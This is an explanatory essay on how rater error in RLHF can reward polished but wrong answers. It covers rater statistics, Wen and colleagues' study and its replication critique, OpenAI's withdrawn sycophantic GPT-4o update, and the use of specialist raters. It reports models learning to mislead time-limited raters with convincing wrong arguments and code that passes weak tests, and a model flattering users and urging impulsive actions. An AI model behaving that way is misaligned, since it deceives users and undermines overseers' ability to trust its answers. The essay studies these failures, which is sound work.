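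Suppose a patient asks whether blood thinners dissolve clots. One answer says flatly that they don't. The other explains, at length and very clearly, how they do, which is wrong. Raters who spot the error always choose the plain answer. Raters who miss it like the polished answer better and choose the plain one only 30% of the time. If a share *s* of the raters spot the error, the plain answer wins this share of comparisons:

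*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.7*s*.

If 80% of raters spot the error, the correct answer wins 86% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it about 1.8 points higher than the wrong one. If 20% spot it, the correct answer wins 44%, and the wrong one scores 0.24 points higher. The two answers score equally when about 29% of raters spot the error.

That threshold depends on how attractive the wrong answer is. If 90% of the raters who missed the error preferred the wrong answer, instead of 70%, at least 44% of all raters would have to spot the error. As models get better at writing, their wrong answers become more attractive, so raters have to catch more errors for training to keep favoring correct answers.

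Training can turn raters' slight preference for a polished but wrong answer into a strong tendency for the model to give it. A lead of 0.24 points means that 56 raters in 100 chose that answer. Developers usually add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best result under this penalty multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(score difference / penalty weight). Suppose the model originally gave each answer half the time and the weight is 0.1. The odds of the wrong answer become exp(0.24/0.1) to 1, or about 11 to 1, so the model gives it about 92% of the time.

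If both answers were correct, training on the raters' preference for polish would improve the model. But the data don't show whether a rater who chose a polished answer had checked it or missed an error. A reward model also applies what it has learned to new questions, so if raters seldom catch medical errors, it may favour polish throughout medicine.

### When more raters make the result worse

A developer who doubts individual raters might ask eleven of them about each pair and keep the majority's choice. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this helps. Suppose an odd number of people choose independently between two options, and each person has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is right more often than one person, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Below 50%, the majority is right less often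 than one person, and its accuracy falls toward zero as more people are added.

When 80% of raters spot the error about blood thinners, a majority of eleven picks the correct answer 99.8% of the time. When only 20% spot it, a single rater picks the correct answer 44% of the time, a majority of eleven 34%, and a majority of 101 about 11%. In that case, training on the choices of an eleven-rater majority would also widen the wrong answer's lead from 0.24 points to 0.66, while training on all eleven votes would leave it at 0.24. Peer prediction might do better, since it doesn't simply favour the most common answer.

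Researchers who model raters' mistakes often assume that every rater chooses the better answer at least half the time. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) multiplies the scores in the Bradley–Terry rule by a number, β, that stands for a rater's expertise on the question. A rater with a very high β nearly always chooses the better answer, and a rater with a β of zero chooses at random. No rater in this model chooses the worse answer more than half the time, so collecting more ratings eventually corrects the mistakes. The raters who miss the error about blood thinners don't fit this model, because they choose the wrong answer 70% of the time.

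Choosing raters well helps even when they are merely unreliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simple control programs on feedback from four simulated teachers, each expert in a different area. One program, which had to make a simulated figure walk, scored 259 when a random teacher judged each comparison and 890 when the most expert one did. On the second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 396 and 756, but scores varied so widely over the five runs that the difference is uncertain. They acknowledge that a developer working with real people can't see who is most expert on each question.

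### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects human raters. In one task, a small language model answered a two-option question about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset.

For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on human judgements from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple.

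In the main experiment, 35 people hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story and three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Lack of time therefore limited both groups more than lack of training.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
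|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, debate judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. Raters misjudged 58.5% of the answers about stories from the model trained on the debate judgements, which is worse than chance. They weren't being lazy, since they used the full three minutes for the stories and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before.

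One faulty program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was worse, but it failed the rater's first test, so the error was easy to catch. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key for the stories and every available test for the programs. Accuracy rose, and raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the weaker training signals. This suggests that those signals had caused most of the problem.

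*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) then examined the code and found that the reward models for the stories did not receive the stories themselves. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received a shortened copy of the story, which in about 87% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, didn't contain enough to settle the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, in answer to about 98% of questions.

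Chandna and colleagues then gave both the reward model and the trained model the full stories, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they hid the stories from the reward model again and shortened the trained model's copy, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern, in which the reward score rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so it also depended on the older model or its instructions.

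Wen and colleagues said that the limits on the reward model were part of the design, because the judges in Khan's experiments hadn't read the stories either. But those judges, unlike the reward model, could see which quotations were genuine.

The story experiment therefore can't show what happens under ordinary training, where a developer would normally try to give the reward model the source. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, in which raters had the full story and still approved far more wrong answers after training. That result still suggests, more narrowly, that if a model trains against a judge that can't check its answers, it can learn to write arguments that also mislead people who could check them but have little time.

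Lay raters are in roughly this position on a specialist question. A reward model without the story resembles a pool of raters in which nobody spots the error about blood thinners, while the repaired experiment resembles a pool well above the 29% threshold. The original result and the failed replication are therefore compatible.

The criticism does less to undermine the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a strict length limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the model trained on every test presumably worked under the same limits, and it misled raters much less. The missing text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

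### Users who liked a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had done well with users in its tests. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

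The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains on several signals, and believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. Training will favour flattery once their ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

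Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Their impressions were the only reason OpenAI had to hold back the update. It gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

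The testers were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. They may have noticed the change because they had spent a lot of time with different versions. Users see only their own conversations, in which the praise may be deserved, but someone who watches the model praise many bad plans can see that the praise means little. Users also rate the advice before they have acted on it. A larger trial would probably have produced the same result with more certainty.

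The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up data alone, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its explanation was an early assessment. OpenAI has since committed to letting testers' impressions block a release even when users' ratings are good.

### What WebGPT's raters had to work with

Some lay ratings involve more than pressing a button. In an online exchange about RLHF, a critic described the usual rater as someone from Mechanical Turk who thinks about a problem for a few seconds, then changed this to a few minutes. A researcher who worked on OpenAI's WebGPT replied that this description was wrong.

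WebGPT's raters usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They received a 17-page manual and had to pass a trial that the researchers marked by hand. They spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison, with the model's sources in front of them. The researcher estimated that getting this kind of rating, rather than a few seconds of a crowdworker's time, took about a third of all the work on WebGPT, or two-thirds including the work on citations. The critic conceded the point about time, but still saw little difference between these raters and ordinary crowdworkers, many of whom also have degrees.

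The disagreement is partly about whether time and sources matter more than knowledge of the subject. WebGPT's raters had far more time and better sources than a typical crowdworker, and could catch an answer that misreported the page it cited. But a degree in another subject doesn't help much with an answer that cites a page correctly and draws the wrong conclusion from it. One WebGPT rater praised the mistaken explanation of Pluto's tilted orbit.

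GPQA gives a rough idea of how well people can do outside their own field with good support. Even with web access, its non-experts apparently knew only about 12% of the answers. If they spotted errors at a similar rate, they would fall well short of the 29% needed in the blood thinner example. But WebGPT's raters mostly judged easier questions.

### The move to specialist raters

On 12 September 2025, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, dismissed at least 500 people who prepared its training data, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider. In an email quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), xAI told them it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day, xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.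 The Decoder reports that staff had taken skills tests shortly before the cuts.

xAI said that its specialists added "huge value", but the announcement included no comparison of their ratings with the generalists'. The decision shows what one developer wanted to pay for. It doesn't show how much better the resulting model was.

Other developers hire specialists through companies such as Mercor. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reported in February 2026 that tens of thousands of experts were working with Mercor. One of them, Alice Chiao, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions as a patient or doctor might, and looks for answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade the answers against criteria they write after consulting others in their field.

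科技迷M (2026) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* that, more than a year earlier, people in the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to be useful. Programming was an exception because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write detailed criteria that could serve as tests in other fields.

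Such criteria, like the dietitians' rules, can show a lay rater what to look for. But they cover only what the specialist thought of beforehand. A model trained on them may learn to meet these criteria while making mistakes elsewhere, much as the faulty programs in Wen's study passed the tests that raters were likely to write.

Mercor, which sells specialists' work, puts its average pay at $111 an hour and the average for AI trainers in general at $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. It also says that demand for its experts is three to four times what it can supply. Mercor has a commercial interest in these figures, so they may be skewed in its favor. At those rates, a developer could buy more than three hours of ordinary rating for the price of one specialist hour. But if most ordinary raters miss an error, collecting more of their ratings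 only measures their mistaken preference more precisely.

A developer may not need specialists for every comparison. Suppose 10% of lay raters and 80% of specialists would spot the error about blood thinners. The correct answer would start to win once specialists made about 27% of the comparisons. A developer could also give specialists only the questions on which lay raters are likely to be misled, but someone has to identify those questions first.

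Hiring specialists doesn't help much if they have no time to check. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who rated answers for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply reduced the time for each task and withheld pay from people who took longer. This gives specialists a reason to approve anything that looks right, and they may miss errors they would have found with more time.

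Generalists also still work as raters. 科技迷M describes a writer called Katya, whom Mercor first hired to write model answers and criteria. After that project ended abruptly, she judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be practising English. A generalist can do this reasonably well, since much of it depends on whether the reader understands the reply.

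### Specialists who each rule out one option

Some questions span more fields than any one specialist knows. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart isn't the problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

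The method needs questions with *K* options, each belonging to a different field, and one specialist per field.

1. For each question, pick one of the specialists at random.
2. Ask only whether the answer belongs to that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says yes, record that option as correct. If the specialist says no, record it as ruled out.
4. Among the questions with a ruled-out option, count how often the model chose that option. Call this share *q*.

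Because the choice of specialist is random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. Whenever the model is wrong, it has therefore chosen the ruled-out option with a chance of 1 in *K* − 1. The specialists catch only that fraction of its errors, so the true error rate is (*K* − 1)*q* and

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

Suppose a model diagnoses 400 patients, each with a disease of the heart, lungs, gut or nerves. For about 100 patients, the randomly chosen specialist confirms that the disease is in his or her field. For the other 300, the specialist rules that field out, but the model had chosen it for 30 of them. Then *q* is 10%, and the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Counting the model as right whenever it avoided the ruled-out field would have given an accuracy of 90%.

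A ruled-out option carries less information than a correct answer. When a model is 70% accurate on questions with four options, a developer needs almost four times as many ruled-out options as correct answers to estimate its accuracy equally precisely. The method becomes impractical when there are many options and the model is usually wrong. In a test on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to name one of 16 industries, the estimate from ruled-out options alone had a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend combining ruled-out options with correct answers. They also used ruled-out options to choose among designs for AI systems, and the chosen designs did better than several hand-built ones.

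No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from existing answer keys, so every reply was correct. Real specialists sometimes fail to recognise a disease in their own field. Suppose they did so for 10 of the 100 patients whose disease they should have confirmed, and the model had diagnosed seven of those ten correctly. The records would count those seven diagnoses as errors. The model would then appear to have chosen the ruled-out option for 37 of 310 patients, and the estimate would fall from 70% to 64%. A model more accurate than the specialists would therefore be penalised for some correct diagnoses. Yin and colleagues suggest existing methods for dealing with biased or uncertain replies, but did not test them here.

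The options also have to divide neatly by field. Those in GPQA's question about the depolarising channel did not, because all four were formulas from quantum physics. Long answers are harder still. If a patient has heart and kidney disease, a cardiologist could approve the heart advice and a kidney specialist the kidney advice, and both could miss that a drug recommended for one condition makes the other worse.
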